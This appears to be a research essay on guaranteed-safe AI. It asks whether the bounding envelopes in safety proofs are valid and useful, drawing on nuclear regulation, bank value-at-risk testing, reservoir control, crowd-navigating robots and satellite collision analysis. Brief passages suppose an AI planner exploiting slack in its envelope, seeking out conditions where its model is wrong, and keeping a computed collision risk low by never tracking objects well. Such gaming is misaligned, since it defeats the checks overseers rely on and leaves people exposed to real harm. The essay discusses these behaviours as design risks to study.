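Nobody had validated the temperature limit, or the accompanying oxidation limit that allows 17% of the cladding to react, for cladding that had been in a working reactor. The NRC explains that both limits came from 1973 experiments on fresh cladding. Later research found new ways the metal becomes brittle, and the NRC concluded that the two limits may not always keep it ductile after an accident. The large margin in the calculated temperature may have protected the plants anyway, but a cautious calculation of the cladding's temperature doesn't show what temperature is safe. A guaranteed-safe AI system would likewise need separate support for the limits in its specification.

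### What nuclear regulators accept now

US federal regulations set out the realistic method with an uncertainty estimate and allow Appendix K as an alternative. According to the eCFR, the online edition of those regulations, *Appendix K to Part 50* was still in force in August 2026.

The IAEA distinguishes several methods by where they put the pessimism:

| Method | Computer code | Starting conditions | Safety equipment | Current status |
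|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Pessimistic | Pessimistic | Pessimistic | Rarely used; suggested only where knowledge is limited |
| Combined | Realistic | Pessimistic | Pessimistic | Common for the accidents a plant must be designed to withstand |
| Realistic with uncertainty | Realistic | Realistic or partly pessimistic | Usually pessimistic | Accepted for some of those accidents |

For the third method, regulators typically require 95% confidence that at least 95% of results meet the limits. A fourth method is realistic throughout and has no uncertainty estimate. It is for other purposes, such as studying accidents more severe than the main design cases.

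Nuclear regulators therefore still want a bound, but they now prefer to put it around the result of a realistic calculation. Under the NRC guide, the physical models should predict the mean of the experimental data, and the uncertainty estimate should include the effect of anything they leave out. This approach required decades of experiments on a well-defined kind of accident. The IAEA still allows the older approach where such evidence is missing, as it usually is for a new AI system.

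Plant owners used the margin that the change released. Glaeser reports that many American utilities applied to run their reactors at higher power, closer to the licensing limits. An AI planner rewarded for output would likewise use any slack in its envelope. The reactor case differs in that regulators review a power increase before it happens, and the analysis covers a set list of accidents. A planner might also seek out conditions under which its model is wrong, whereas a pipe doesn't break because the heat-transfer formula is wrong.

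### Banks and their daily losses

A bank's *value-at-risk* is an estimate of the daily loss that its trading portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, usually 1%. It is a probability bound like the reservoir's limit of 0.001, with the advantage that the bank can test it every trading day.

In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, introduced a back-test for these estimates. Supervisors count the *exceptions*, meaning days in the last 250 on which the loss was greater than the value-at-risk. The count determines a multiplier, which is applied to the value-at-risk to set how much capital the bank must hold. If days are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of landing in each zone:

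| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3 | 89% | 44% |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 3.4–3.85 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.02% | 3% |

A year of daily data is a weak test even of a 1% bound, because a bank whose losses exceed the bound at twice the intended rate still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone.

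The back-test is also one-sided. A bank that doubles an accurate value-at-risk estimate will almost certainly stay in the green zone. It must hold more capital, which is costly, but the test itself does not penalize excessive caution.

Many banks reported wide bounds. In *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) examined the six largest Canadian commercial banks. Over 7,354 trading days, losses should have exceeded the banks' bounds about 74 times, but they did so only twice. The researchers estimated that the banks overstated their risk by between 19% and 79%. They attributed this to extreme caution and to the way the banks added up risks from different businesses, which didn't fully account for gains in one business offsetting losses in another.

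*How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2002) had found a similar pattern at six large American banks. Most set their bounds too wide on average, but the losses that exceeded the bounds tended to come close together, and some were far beyond them. Many of these losses occurred during the market turmoil of late summer and autumn 1998. A simple statistical model based only on each bank's past daily profits and losses adjusted faster to changes in volatility than the banks' own models, and gave comparable protection with a lower average value-at-risk.

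So the bounds were too wide in calm markets and too narrow in a crisis. The back-test can't detect this directly because it counts exceptions regardless of when they occur. A bank with four exceptions in a year stays in the green zone even if all four fall in one week. But if the chance of an exception is at most 1% whatever came before, four in a week should almost never happen. A betting sceptic who bet only on days after an exception would have tested whether the 1% limit held on those days.

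Counting exceptions also ignores their size, which gives traders a way to hide risk. Suppose a portfolio gains 1 on 99.1% of days and loses 100 on the other 0.9%. Its 99% value-at-risk shows no loss, because losses occur on fewer than 1% of days. The portfolio makes a small profit on average and would pass the back-test in about 92% of years. A trader who has to keep value-at-risk low therefore has a reason to choose this portfolio.

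Later rules addressed several of these problems. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Basel Committee added a second value-at-risk, calculated as if markets were under severe stress. In 2019, it completed a reform of its trading rules that replaced value-at-risk in the main capital calculation with *expected shortfall*, the average loss over the worst 2.5% of days. For the portfolio above, expected shortfall is about 35, so it reflects the risk that value-at-risk missed.

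The reform kept the counting of exceptions and extended it to individual trading desks. After two decades of one-sided testing, the Basel Committee also added a test of accuracy, which checks whether the daily profits and losses in a desk's risk model are close to those from the bank's own pricing systems. A desk can fail this test even if it has no exceptions.

Banking is the closest of the three cases to an AI that chooses its own actions, because traders can know how the bound works and select positions accordingly. The back-test also covers the positions they chose. But a trader can change positions overnight, and the last 250 days are then weak evidence about the new portfolio. An AI can also change its plans, perhaps much faster. And a bank can usually survive several exceptions because its capital absorbs the losses. A safety specification may concern an event that must not happen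 even once, in which case nobody can wait for ten exceptions before concluding that the model is wrong.

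## How does too much caution make the model useless?

The Canadian banks that overstated their risk had to hold extra capital, but they could keep trading. A loose envelope in a safety proof can do more harm, because if it is too wide, no plan passes. The reservoir starts at 60, must not go above 100, and can release at most 15 a day. If the envelope allows an inflow of up to $w$ a day, with $w$ above 15, the verifier can guarantee that the reservoir stays within its limit for $40/(w-15)$ days, rounded down.

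| Highest daily inflow in the envelope | Worst-case daily rise, gates fully open | Days provably safe |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | No limit |
| 18 | 3 | 13 |
| 25 | 10 | 4 |
| 35 | 20 | 2 |
| 55 | 40 | 1 |
| 60 | 45 | 0 |

If the bound is above 55, no permitted action is provably safe even for one day. The threshold can be much lower if the task needs a longer guarantee. For example, if the village below the dam takes three days to evacuate, the controller is useful only if it can guarantee safety for three days. Any bound above about 28 is then as useless as a bound of 60.

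Switching the AI off would also need a proof, and none exists in this case. With a bound of 60, tomorrow's worst-case level is 105 with the gates fully open and 120 with them shut. Opening the gates is clearly better, but a verifier that only accepts or rejects plans can't help choose between them. It would have to report the lowest worst case it can find, and someone would have to decide in advance whether the controller may act on a plan that fails verification.

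### Boxes around boxes

Some of an envelope's excess width comes from the verifier's approximations. A verifier can rarely store the exact set of states a system may reach, so it encloses the set in a simple shape, such as a box, and starts the next step from that shape. The corners of the box then count as possible states, and the next box must enclose everything that could follow from them. Engineers call the resulting growth the *wrapping effect*.

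Suppose two quantities oscillate together, and each time step rotates the pair by 45 degrees around the origin. At first the possible states fill a square with sides of 1, centred on the origin. After one step they fill a tilted square, and the smallest upright box around it has sides of $\sqrt{2}$. Rotating that box and enclosing it again gives sides of 2. After eight steps the real states are back in the original square, but the computed box has sides of $(\sqrt{2})^8 = 16$. Shorter steps make the overestimate worse. With steps of one degree, the box is about 480 times too wide after a full turn.

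For linear systems like this one, *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) proves that an algorithm can reach any chosen accuracy by shortening its time steps, but only if it does not feed each computed set into the next step. The box's orientation also affects how tight the bound is. *Lagrangian Reachability* (2017) encloses an ellipse of possible states in a box aligned with the ellipse's axes, and then in a much larger one aligned with the model's coordinates. For an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide, tilted by 45 degrees, the second box has about five times the area of the first.

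Another remedy is to split the uncertain region, follow each piece separately and take the union of the results. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) develops this approach for systems controlled by neural networks. Cutting the original square into 100 smaller ones reduces the final width in the 45-degree example from 16 to 2.5. But with ten uncertain quantities, cutting each into ten parts would give ten billion boxes.

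In hard cases, the set of states that the model can reach grows without limit. Lützow and colleagues bound the error of their linear approximation over this whole set. A larger set gives a larger error bound, which enlarges the set at the next step. Friction in their industrial robot changes so sharply near zero velocity that this calculation diverged for some of the fitted models, even though the runs lasted only half a second.

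### Every quantity at its worst

Bounds also get looser when the verifier lets each uncertain quantity take its worst value independently, even though the quantities are linked. In robust decision processes, where a planner wants a plan that works for every transition probability in a set, researchers call this *rectangular uncertainty*. The worst case can combine one member of the set today with a different one tomorrow.

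Suppose a sensor trips each day with a fixed probability $p$ between 0.2 and 0.8, and a fault occurs if it trips today but not tomorrow. The chance of a fault is $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 0.25. A rectangular model can choose a different $p$ for each day. It can use 0.8 for today and 0.2 for tomorrow, so its upper bound on the chance of a fault is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$.

Verifiers accept this loss because rectangular uncertainty lets them find the worst case one step at a time, working backwards from the end. Without it, they would have to track dependencies across the whole history, which is computationally intractable in general.

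The reservoir's range of 0 to 25 has the same kind of slack. Up to 5 of the 25 comes from the upstream dam, and the proof assumes the dam releases 5 every day. If that dam holds only 10 units in total, the worst case after $n$ days is $60 + 5n + 10$, so the verifier can guarantee six days instead of four.

Wider sets aren't necessarily safer either. Lützow and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that bounds the prediction error at each step independently. On the simulated drone, the simpler method's sets were 30% wider in each dimension but covered 91% of new runs, compared with 97% for the main method.

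### Plans that can't react

A verifier that checks a fixed schedule ignores everything the controller will learn on the way. Add the town's requirement that the level stay at 20 or above, and the rule that the gates release at least 5 a day. If a schedule releases a total of $R$ over $n$ days, the level must stay high enough when the river is dry and low enough when it floods:

$$60 - R \ge 20, \qquad 60 + 25n - R \le 100.$$

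So $R$ must be at least $25n - 40$ and at most 40, which is possible for three days but not for four.

With the same envelope and gates, a controller that reads the level each morning can guarantee four. It releases 15 on the first day. After that, it releases 15 whenever the level is above 60, and 5 otherwise.

Trautman (2013) explains in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that finding the best response to every possible sequence of observations is intractable for a robot among many people, because there are too many possible futures. Robot planners usually choose a fixed path instead and replan when new observations arrive. Replanning improves the robot's behavior, but a verifier that judges each path as though the robot would follow it blindly will still reject paths that are safe for a robot that can react.

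### A margin on every margin

When several teams each add a reasonable safety margin, the combined margin can be far too large. Suppose the river can deliver at most 20 a day. The hydrologists add 25% and report 25. The dam engineers and then the software team each add another 25%, so the verifier receives a bound of about 39. With each added margin, the period for which the verifier can prove safety shrinks, from eight days to four, then two, then one.

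A single toolchain can also count the same error twice. The models that Lützow and colleagues fit already include an allowance for the error of the linear approximation. Standard verification software doesn't account for this allowance and encloses the error again, which makes the sets larger than necessary.

### When learning a fact widens the bounds

One problem with credal sets is that an observation can widen the bounds on an event whatever the observation turns out to be. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect, which they called *dilation*, in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993).

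Suppose long records put the chance of a flood tomorrow at exactly 1%. A new gauge upstream shows either a warning or an all-clear. If the installer connected it correctly, it warns exactly when a flood is coming, and if the installer swapped two wires, it does the reverse. All anyone can say is that the chance $q$ of a correct installation is between 0.1 and 0.9, whether or not a flood is coming. On the gauge's first day it shows a warning, and Bayes' rule gives

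$$P(\text{flood} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{0.01\,q}{0.01\,q + 0.99\,(1-q)},$$

which is anywhere from 0.1% to 8.3%. An all-clear gives exactly the same range. If the specification accepts a 2% risk, the verifier approves the plan before anyone looks at the gauge and rejects it afterwards, whatever the gauge shows. The controller would do better to cover the display. Someone with a single probability distribution never expects to lose by looking at free information, so critics treat this as a serious fault in credal sets.

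I think the wider range accurately reflects what was known. The 1% was an average over days with warnings and days with all-clears, and nobody knew the risk on either kind of day. But this doesn't settle what the controller should do.

Another reply is to verify a whole policy in advance. The policy "carry on whatever the gauge shows" has a risk of exactly 1% under every distribution in the set, so it passes. The controller must then keep to the policy after a reading, even though a fresh assessment would reject it. Making the uncertainty rectangular removes this conflict, but the range is then 0.1% to 8.3% from the start, so the verifier never approves the plan. In this example the problem is also temporary. A gauge with swapped wires would show a warning on 99 days in 100, so a few more readings would nearly settle whether the wires are swapped.

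*Belief inertia* can last forever. Suppose the engineers know nothing about the daily chance of a flood and start with a credal set that contains every prior over it. One prior puts all its probability on a chance of 0.5, another on 0.999, and no run of dry days changes either. After ten years without a flood, the upper probability of a flood tomorrow is still practically 1. Excluding the priors that put all their probability on one value doesn't help, because the set still contains priors that come arbitrarily close to doing so.

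The usual cure is to limit how stubborn a prior may be. In a model due to the statistician Peter Walley, each prior carries the weight of $s$ imaginary observations. After $k$ floods in $n$ days, the probability of a flood tomorrow lies between

$$\frac{k}{n+s} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{k+s}{n+s}.$$

With $s = 2$ and 1,000 dry days, the range is 0 to 0.2%. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail avoids inertia differently, by discarding theories that the data have made implausible. Both methods avoid it by excluding some of the opinions in the vacuous set, and someone has to choose $s$ for the first method or the cut-off for the second.

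### The freezing robot

The best-documented case of excessive caution comes from robots that move among people. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe and the robot stops. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the "freezing robot" problem.

In the later thesis, Trautman showed that predicting each person's movements more precisely can't solve the problem in general. Many researchers had tried this because, without new measurements, the predicted region around each person expands at every step until the regions cover the floor. But the problem remains even if the planner knows every person's future path exactly, as long as it treats those paths as fixed. As more people enter a room of fixed size, their paths fill it, and the penalty for the robot's best route rises without limit. Uncertainty makes this worse. Better prediction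 and frequent re-planning therefore help only below some density of people.

People get through crowds because they make room for one another. Trautman's planner predicts the movements of the robot and the people jointly, and gives low probability to futures in which the robot and a person come too close. It can therefore predict that a gap will open.

Trautman first tested this on video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In each of ten runs, the planners got the same start and goal as a real pedestrian who had crossed the crowd. The planner that ignored cooperation took paths about 6% longer than the pedestrians', usually going around the crowd, while the cooperative planner's paths were about 2% shorter. But the people in the video had made room for a pedestrian, so the test couldn't show that they would make room for a robot.

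The next test was in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime, where a robot had to travel six metres through the crowd. Trautman watched each run and stopped the robot if a collision seemed imminent, and those runs counted as unsafe. The planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for the cooperative planner. A simpler cooperative planner, with cruder predictions of each person's path, was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs, so modelling cooperation mattered more than predicting individuals well. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all of these planners consistently failed.

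The overcautious planner was also the more dangerous one, because it avoided the crowd by creeping along the walls, where the robot couldn't steer precisely enough. A guaranteed-safe system whose model included the steering error would have rejected the wall route too, leaving the robot with no approved route.

### What later robots achieved

*TASC* (2026) still attributes freezing to planners that don't model how people make room. Newer methods freeze much less, though this has mostly been shown in simulation.

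Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a neural network to steer through 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in a square three metres across, then tested it with up to 21. They compared it with ORCA, a standard geometric method in which each party takes half the responsibility for avoiding a collision. As the crowd grew from 11 to 21, ORCA's rate of reaching the goal without a collision fell from 95% to 75%, even though it was given everyone's exact position and velocity. The network's rate fell from 96% to 86%, and it spent less than 1% of the time frozen.

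*HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a robot join groups of people who are already walking in a suitable direction. The paper tests this method on recorded pedestrian data in two settings. In one, simulated people react to the robot, and in the other they ignore it and repeat their recorded movements.

| Planner | Do people react? | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average time |
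|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd | Yes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 19 s |
| Same, without crowd-following | Yes | 98% | 0% | 2% | 28 s |
| ORCA | Yes | 77% | 0% | 23% | 43 s |
| HiCrowd | No | 88% | 12% | 0% | 22 s |
| Same, without crowd-following | No | 76% | 9% | 15% | 41 s |
| ORCA | No | 61% | 26% | 13% | 41 s |

All three planners collided with people, but only when the people didn't react to them, so much of the planners' safety came from people's reactions. Some researchers now deliberately remove that help. In *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), the 20 simulated people avoid one another but ignore the robot, so it can't succeed by forcing them aside.

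Zhu and colleagues also ran 20 trials in a busy museum, with a supervisor holding the robot's handle, and saw no significant freezing or collisions. Under the zero-failure formula, 20 clean trials rule out a failure rate above 14% with 95% confidence. These trials are good evidence that the robot is useful, but they provide very little support for a safety guarantee.

### Measuring usefulness

The simplest measure is the size of the envelope relative to a reference. Lützow and colleagues add up the volume $V$ of a model's output sets over a run, divide it by the same total for a reference model, and take a root:

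$$\sigma = \left(\frac{V}{V_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{1/d},$$

where $d$ is the number of outputs. They then average $\sigma$ over the test runs. The root turns a ratio of volumes into a ratio of widths, so $\sigma = 2$ means sets twice as wide in each dimension. This is easy to compute without choosing a task. It also counts width that no specification cares about, such as the dry end of the inflow range in a flood proof.

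A more direct measure is the share of worthwhile plans that the verifier can still approve. Suppose the river can deliver at most 18 a day, and the plan is to run the reservoir for four days from a starting level between 20 and 100. The plan is safe from any starting level up to 88. With a bound of 25, the verifier approves it up to 60, which is 59% of the safe range. With a bound of 30 the share is 29%, and with 35 it is zero. Computing the share requires knowing which plans are really safe, which in practice takes a testbed or a better model, as in the comparison that Wang and colleagues propose. The share also depends on which plans count as worthwhile, because an envelope may permit many plans that keep the gates open but rule out the only one that generates electricity.

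*Performance lost* compares the best plan that passes with the best plan that would be safe in reality. If performance is measured by stored water, using a bound of 25 instead of 18 loses 28 units, because the four-day plan must start from 60 instead of 88.

Indirect measures of excessive caution can mislead. Zhu and colleagues report the share of time steps in which the robot's speed drops to zero. With people who reacted to the robot, ORCA stood still for only 1.3% of steps, yet it ran out of time in 23% of runs because it often kept moving without heading towards the goal.

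### Tightening the envelope

It is best to start by removing the slack that comes from the calculation, because this takes computer time and better algorithms but no new facts about the world. Finer boxes and policies that react to observations both reduce this kind of slack. Every other remedy adds a claim that someone has to validate.

A narrower operating domain can lengthen the guarantee. If the controller runs only in the dry season, and inflow then never exceeds 18, the guarantee grows from four days to thirteen. It then also depends on the operators being able to tell when the dry season ends. In the dry season the verifier would approve a level of 97 for one more day, but under the wet-season bound of 25 no action is provably safe from that level, so the controller has to lower the reservoir before the season changes. Limits on crowd density raise the same problem for robots. Zhang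 and colleagues mention a hospital corridor that is nearly empty at night but reaches two people per square metre at a shift change, when the robot may be halfway along it.

Under the bound of 25, shortening the proof's horizon to one day allows any level up to 90. But from 90 the level may reach 100 by the next morning, and then no action can be proved safe. A short proof is safe to rely on only if it also shows that the system ends in a state where some safe action remains. Zhu and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they removed crowd-following from their robot. It planned a few steps ahead, chose paths that looked clear, and got stuck among people coming the other way.

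**Frequent re-planning.** If only 10 arrives on the first day, the level falls to 55 with the gates fully open, and the verifier can issue a new four-day guarantee. Re-planning reduces unnecessary caution when less arrives than in the worst case. It gains nothing if 25 arrives every day, and it relies on accurate, timely measurements. Some robot planners also keep the predicted uncertainty about each person at the level of the sensor noise, because they will soon look again. A proof can't rely on observations that haven't been made yet, so it has to cover every result they might give.

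**Modelling dependence.** The limit of 10 units on the upstream dam's stored water added two days to the guarantee. That limit fails if rain refills the dam during the same four or five days, which is quite likely in a flood. Assuming that errors in separate parts are independent carries a similar risk. If ten parts each have an error between −1 and 1, the total can reach 10. If the errors are independent and evenly spread over that range, the total stays within 6 at least 99.9% of the time. But a single common cause can push all ten the same way. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues name correlations between the parts' errors as a way to tighten their combined models, and any such correlation has to hold in the conditions that matter, not just in tests. Trautman's planner models people as cooperating with the robot, so their actions depend on what it does. If an envelope treats that cooperation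 as a fact, the proof no longer covers a person who doesn't notice the robot because they are looking at a phone.

**Removing the hazard physically.** If the dam's owners enlarge the gates so that they can release 25 a day instead of 15, the level can't rise while the gates are fully open and the inflow stays within 25. The four-day guarantee then has no time limit, even though the envelope for the river is unchanged. Even with the bound of 60, engineers can now prove the dam safe for one day. The equivalent for a robot is to limit its speed. Trautman's robot had a top speed of 0.3 metres per second, so it halted almost at once when told to. These changes cost money or reduce performance, and they add new assumptions. For the dam, the gates must open on command, and the village downstream must be able to cope with 25 a day. Engineers can check both far more easily than they can check the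 largest flood the river will ever produce.

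## Are bounds easier to validate than accurate predictions?

Some bounds, such as the capacity of a dam's gates, are easy to check, but others, such as the size of a river's largest flood, are not. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI still argue that bounds are generally easier to justify than accurate forecasts.

### True without being exact

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the approach, gives the example of a model that sets only an upper limit of 50 on a temperature. The limit can be correct even if nobody knows what the temperature will be, and a safety proof may not require a more exact prediction.

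Bounds are easier to validate than accurate predictions when they only specify which outcomes are possible. To support an inflow range of 0 to 25, a hydrologist doesn't have to know how often the inflow is 12. But if the model limits the chance of an inflow above 25 to 0.001, the hydrologist still has to justify that probability.

One of the post's examples is a prediction rather than a bound. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The simulation predicted the ball's motion well enough for the robot to learn to beat most people, but it didn't cover everything the ball might do, and the post acknowledges that the simplification has no certified error bound.

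### Repairing a model that turns out wrong

A refuted envelope is easy to repair. If the river delivers 28, the engineers can widen the range to 0 to 28. Every reading inside the old range is also inside the new one, so the earlier evidence still counts. A forecaster who adjusts a model after a bad day may make it fit the earlier days worse. Widening also helps when experts disagree. If one of two proposed ranges is valid, a range that covers both is valid too, while the average of two forecasts may be wrong even if one of them was right.

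Widening the bounds can invalidate a safety proof, because it adds behaviours that the proof doesn't cover. With inflows of up to 28, the worst-case level rises by 13 a day and reaches 112 on day four, so the four-day guarantee for the reservoir fails. A three-day guarantee would still hold, because the level can reach at most 99 by then. Widening is therefore an easy repair only if the old proof had enough margin.

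### When worse data lower the computed risk

Another argument for bounds is that a precise probability can mislead even when it is calculated correctly. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) shows this for satellites that pass close to another object. Operators track both objects, estimate their positions at closest approach, and compute the probability that the distance between them will be less than their combined radius. If the probability is too high, they move the satellite.

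Let $R$ be the combined radius, $D$ the estimated miss distance and $S$ the standard deviation of the error in the objects' relative position. Suppose the estimated miss is five times the combined radius. The standard calculation then gives these probabilities:

| Tracking error $S$ | Computed probability of collision |
|---|---|
| $1.6R$ | 0.2% |
| $3.5R$ | 1.5% |
| $20R$ | 0.12% |
| $160R$ | 0.002% |

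As tracking gets worse, the computed collision risk rises at first, but beyond a certain point it falls. Aerospace researchers call this *probability dilution*. As the tracking error grows, the calculation spreads the probability over a larger area, so less of it falls on the small region where the objects would collide.

Dilution also limits how high the computed risk can ever be. The highest value occurs when the best estimate is a direct hit, with $D = 0$:

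$$P_{\max} = 1 - e^{-R^2/(2S^2)}.$$

If $S$ is ten times $R$, the calculated probability of a collision is at most 0.5%, so the analyst will always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. Ratios this large are normal, because satellites are metres across and their paths are usually uncertain by hundreds of metres.

A low alarm threshold solves only part of the problem. CARA, a NASA group, treated computed collision probabilities above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold would flag 91% of impending head-on collisions if the tracking error $S$ is 10 times the objects' combined radius $R$, and 65% if it is 20 times. It would flag none once $S$ exceeds about $34R$, which is about 170 metres for two objects with a combined radius of five metres.

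The calculation would make sense if the objects' paths were themselves random. Suppose two satellites are on a collision course and a faulty thruster pushes one in a random direction. A stronger push makes a collision less likely. Poor tracking changes only the estimate, not the satellites' paths.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to *additivity*, the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. With poor data, an analyst has little reason to believe a collision is coming, and additivity turns this lack of belief into a strong belief that no collision is coming.

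Their *false confidence theorem* shows that the problem is general. Let $\theta$ be the true value of a quantity that an analyst infers from random data. Suppose the analyst's conclusion is always a probability distribution with a density that has a finite maximum, as in most Bayesian analyses. Then for any $\alpha$ and $p$ between 0 and 1, there is a region $A$ that does *not* contain $\theta$, such that

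$$\Pr\big(\text{Bel}(A) \ge 1-\alpha\big) \ge p,$$

where $\text{Bel}(A)$ is the probability that the analyst gives to the false claim that $\theta$ is in $A$. For example, there is always some false claim that will receive at least 99% belief from at least 99% of the datasets the analyst might collect.

The proof uses a region around the true value, small enough that the analyst's distribution gives it a probability of at most $\alpha$ in at least a share $p$ of possible datasets. Such a region exists because the density is finite. In those datasets, the distribution gives a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ to the false claim that the true value lies outside the region.

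A comment on *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the theorem's result to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have been nearly certain that the bullet would land outside that circle, and being wrong about that is not paradoxical. This is a fair objection to the theorem as a general argument against probabilities, because the theorem guarantees that some false claim will be believed, but not that anyone cares about that claim. Balch and colleagues agree that analysts have to check case by case whether the affected claims matter.

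They matter for satellites because the collision region is small and was not chosen after the fact. The reservoir is different because an overflow is any level above 100. If a forecast puts tomorrow's level at 80 with a standard deviation of 10, the computed chance of an overflow is 2.3%. With a standard deviation of 40, the chance is 31%, and it approaches one half as the uncertainty grows further. Poor data therefore raise the computed risk, as they should. Dilution is a danger when the harmful outcomes make up a small part of a large space of possibilities.

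### Is the low probability wrong?

The same comment argues that a low collision probability is correct when we know almost nothing about two satellites, because few pairs ever collide. Suppose the combined radius is 5 metres, and the tracking error and the estimated miss are both 1 kilometre. The standard collision probability is then less than one in 100,000. If true miss distances are spread evenly over the surrounding area, pairs with such data will collide at that rate.

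But among pairs that really are on a collision course, about 61% would have an estimated miss distance of at least 1 kilometre. The data are therefore almost no evidence that this particular pair is safe, and the low probability mainly reflects how rare collisions are. An operator who relies on that probability will have as many collisions as if nobody had tracked the satellites. An AI planner required to save fuel and keep the computed risk below 0.00044 could exploit this by never tracking objects well enough to trigger an alarm, in which case it would never move a satellite or prevent a collision.

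Some statisticians think the problem is the particular distribution used, rather than the use of a distribution at all. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2026) respond to Balch and colleagues in *Confidence in confidence distributions!* by defending *confidence distributions*, which are built so that the intervals read from them contain the truth as often as stated. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) describes their simulation, in which the true distance was 1.99 and the combined radius was 2, so the satellites just collided. The average confidence in a collision stayed close to one half, however poor the tracking. In the example with 1-kilometre errors, a confidence distribution for the miss distance assigns a collision about 61% confidence. *Space Oddity?* also concludes that the usual collision probability can be badly biased, but that highly accurate inference about the miss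 distance is possible.

So a single distribution can avoid dilution if statisticians build it around the safety question. But the 61% measures how compatible the data are with a collision, not what share of such pairs will collide, so it is closer to a bound than to a forecast.

### An envelope for satellites

As a remedy, Balch and colleagues propose that the operator draw an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position 99.9% of the time, and act whenever the two ellipsoids overlap or come within the satellites' combined radius of each other. If a collision is coming and there is no alarm, at least one ellipsoid must have missed its satellite, and the chance of that is at most 0.23%. Worse tracking makes the ellipsoids larger, so it causes more alarms instead of fewer.

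But the overlap test is very cautious. If each position has an error of 200 metres in every direction, the ellipsoids overlap whenever the estimated positions are within about 1.6 kilometres of each other. Moving a satellite every time this happens would be expensive, so Balch and colleagues expect careful operators to collect more tracking data first if they have time.

The envelope also depends on a prediction, because its size is based on the same assumption as the collision probability, that tracking errors follow a normal distribution with no bias and a known spread. If the errors are twice as large as the operator thinks, each ellipsoid contains its satellite only 74% of the time. The operator still needs an accurate model of the tracking errors, even without needing a probability for the satellites' positions.

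### Do bounds need less data?

A comparison of sample sizes seems to favour bounds strongly. At 95% confidence, 299 cases without a miss show that the miss rate is below 1%. To estimate an arbitrary probability to within 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}400$$

cases, or about 62 times as many.

However, the two tasks differ in more than one way. The first sets only an upper limit, and it also concerns a rare event. We can separate the two effects by adding two more tasks:

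| Task, at 95% confidence | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Show that a probability is below 0.01, if the event never occurs in the test | 299 |
| Show that a forecast of 0.001 is correct to within 0.01, if the event never occurs in the test | 271 |
| Set an upper limit 0.01 above the observed frequency, whatever that frequency is | About 15,000 |
| Estimate a probability to within 0.01 in both directions, whatever it is | About 18,400 |

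Asking only for an upper limit reduces the number of cases needed by less than a fifth. Nearly all the rest of the difference comes from the event being rare, because frequencies vary most from sample to sample when the probability is near one half and hardly at all when it is near zero. A predictive model that gives the bad event a near-zero probability therefore takes about as many cases to check as a bound. In the table it takes slightly fewer, because a forecast of 0.001 is correct to within 0.01 as long as the true probability is no higher than 0.011.

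An error of 0.01 is a weak standard for a rare event, though. A forecast of 0.001 would meet it even if the true probability were ten times as high. To estimate a true rate of 0.001 to within a tenth of its value, testers need to see about 380 events, which takes about 380,000 cases. If the specification allows a rate of 1%, testers don't need this much precision, and establishing the bound takes far fewer cases. But if the specification allows at most 0.0011, establishing the bound takes about 270,000 cases. The reduction depends on how far the real risk is below the acceptable one, and it mostly disappears when the two are close.

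Bounds may also be easier to validate than a full predictive model when there are many quantities, because the predictive model gives a probability to every combination of them. Twenty yes-or-no quantities have more than a million combinations. An envelope needs only one check per case, to see whether the combination that occurred was inside it. This advantage disappears for someone who cares about a single bad event, because they can test the forecast for that event alone.

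### Extremes and unfamiliar actions

Bounds may be harder to validate than forecasts because they depend on extreme events. The upper limit of an inflow range depends on the largest floods, which may not be in the records at all. A forecast's score comes mostly from ordinary days, and the records contain plenty of those.

Suppose the records show that inflow exceeds 15 on one day in 100 and 25 on one day in 1,000. Very different rivers could fit these records. In one, each tenfold drop in probability adds 10 to the inflow, so the inflow exceeded on one day in a million is 55. In another, each tenfold drop multiplies the inflow by 5/3, so the same figure is about 116. The two rivers can behave identically on 999 days out of 1,000, and a daily forecaster could do equally well on both. But in the safety proof, the verifier can guarantee one day without overflow from a level of 60 if the bound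 is 55, and can guarantee nothing if the bound is 116.

The modeller can't collect enough data in a reasonable time to tell which river it is, and so has to rely on physical knowledge of the valley and the weather. A probability for extreme floods would be hard to validate for the same reason. So the argument shows that bounds are harder to validate than forecasts of ordinary days, but not that they are harder to validate than accurate forecasts of disasters.

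A safety proof requires its world model to be reliable for every action the AI may choose, including those a planner finds by searching for errors in the model. This is true whether the model bounds outcomes or predicts them. A forecaster can build a good record on familiar actions alone, but that record would not be enough to support a safety proof.

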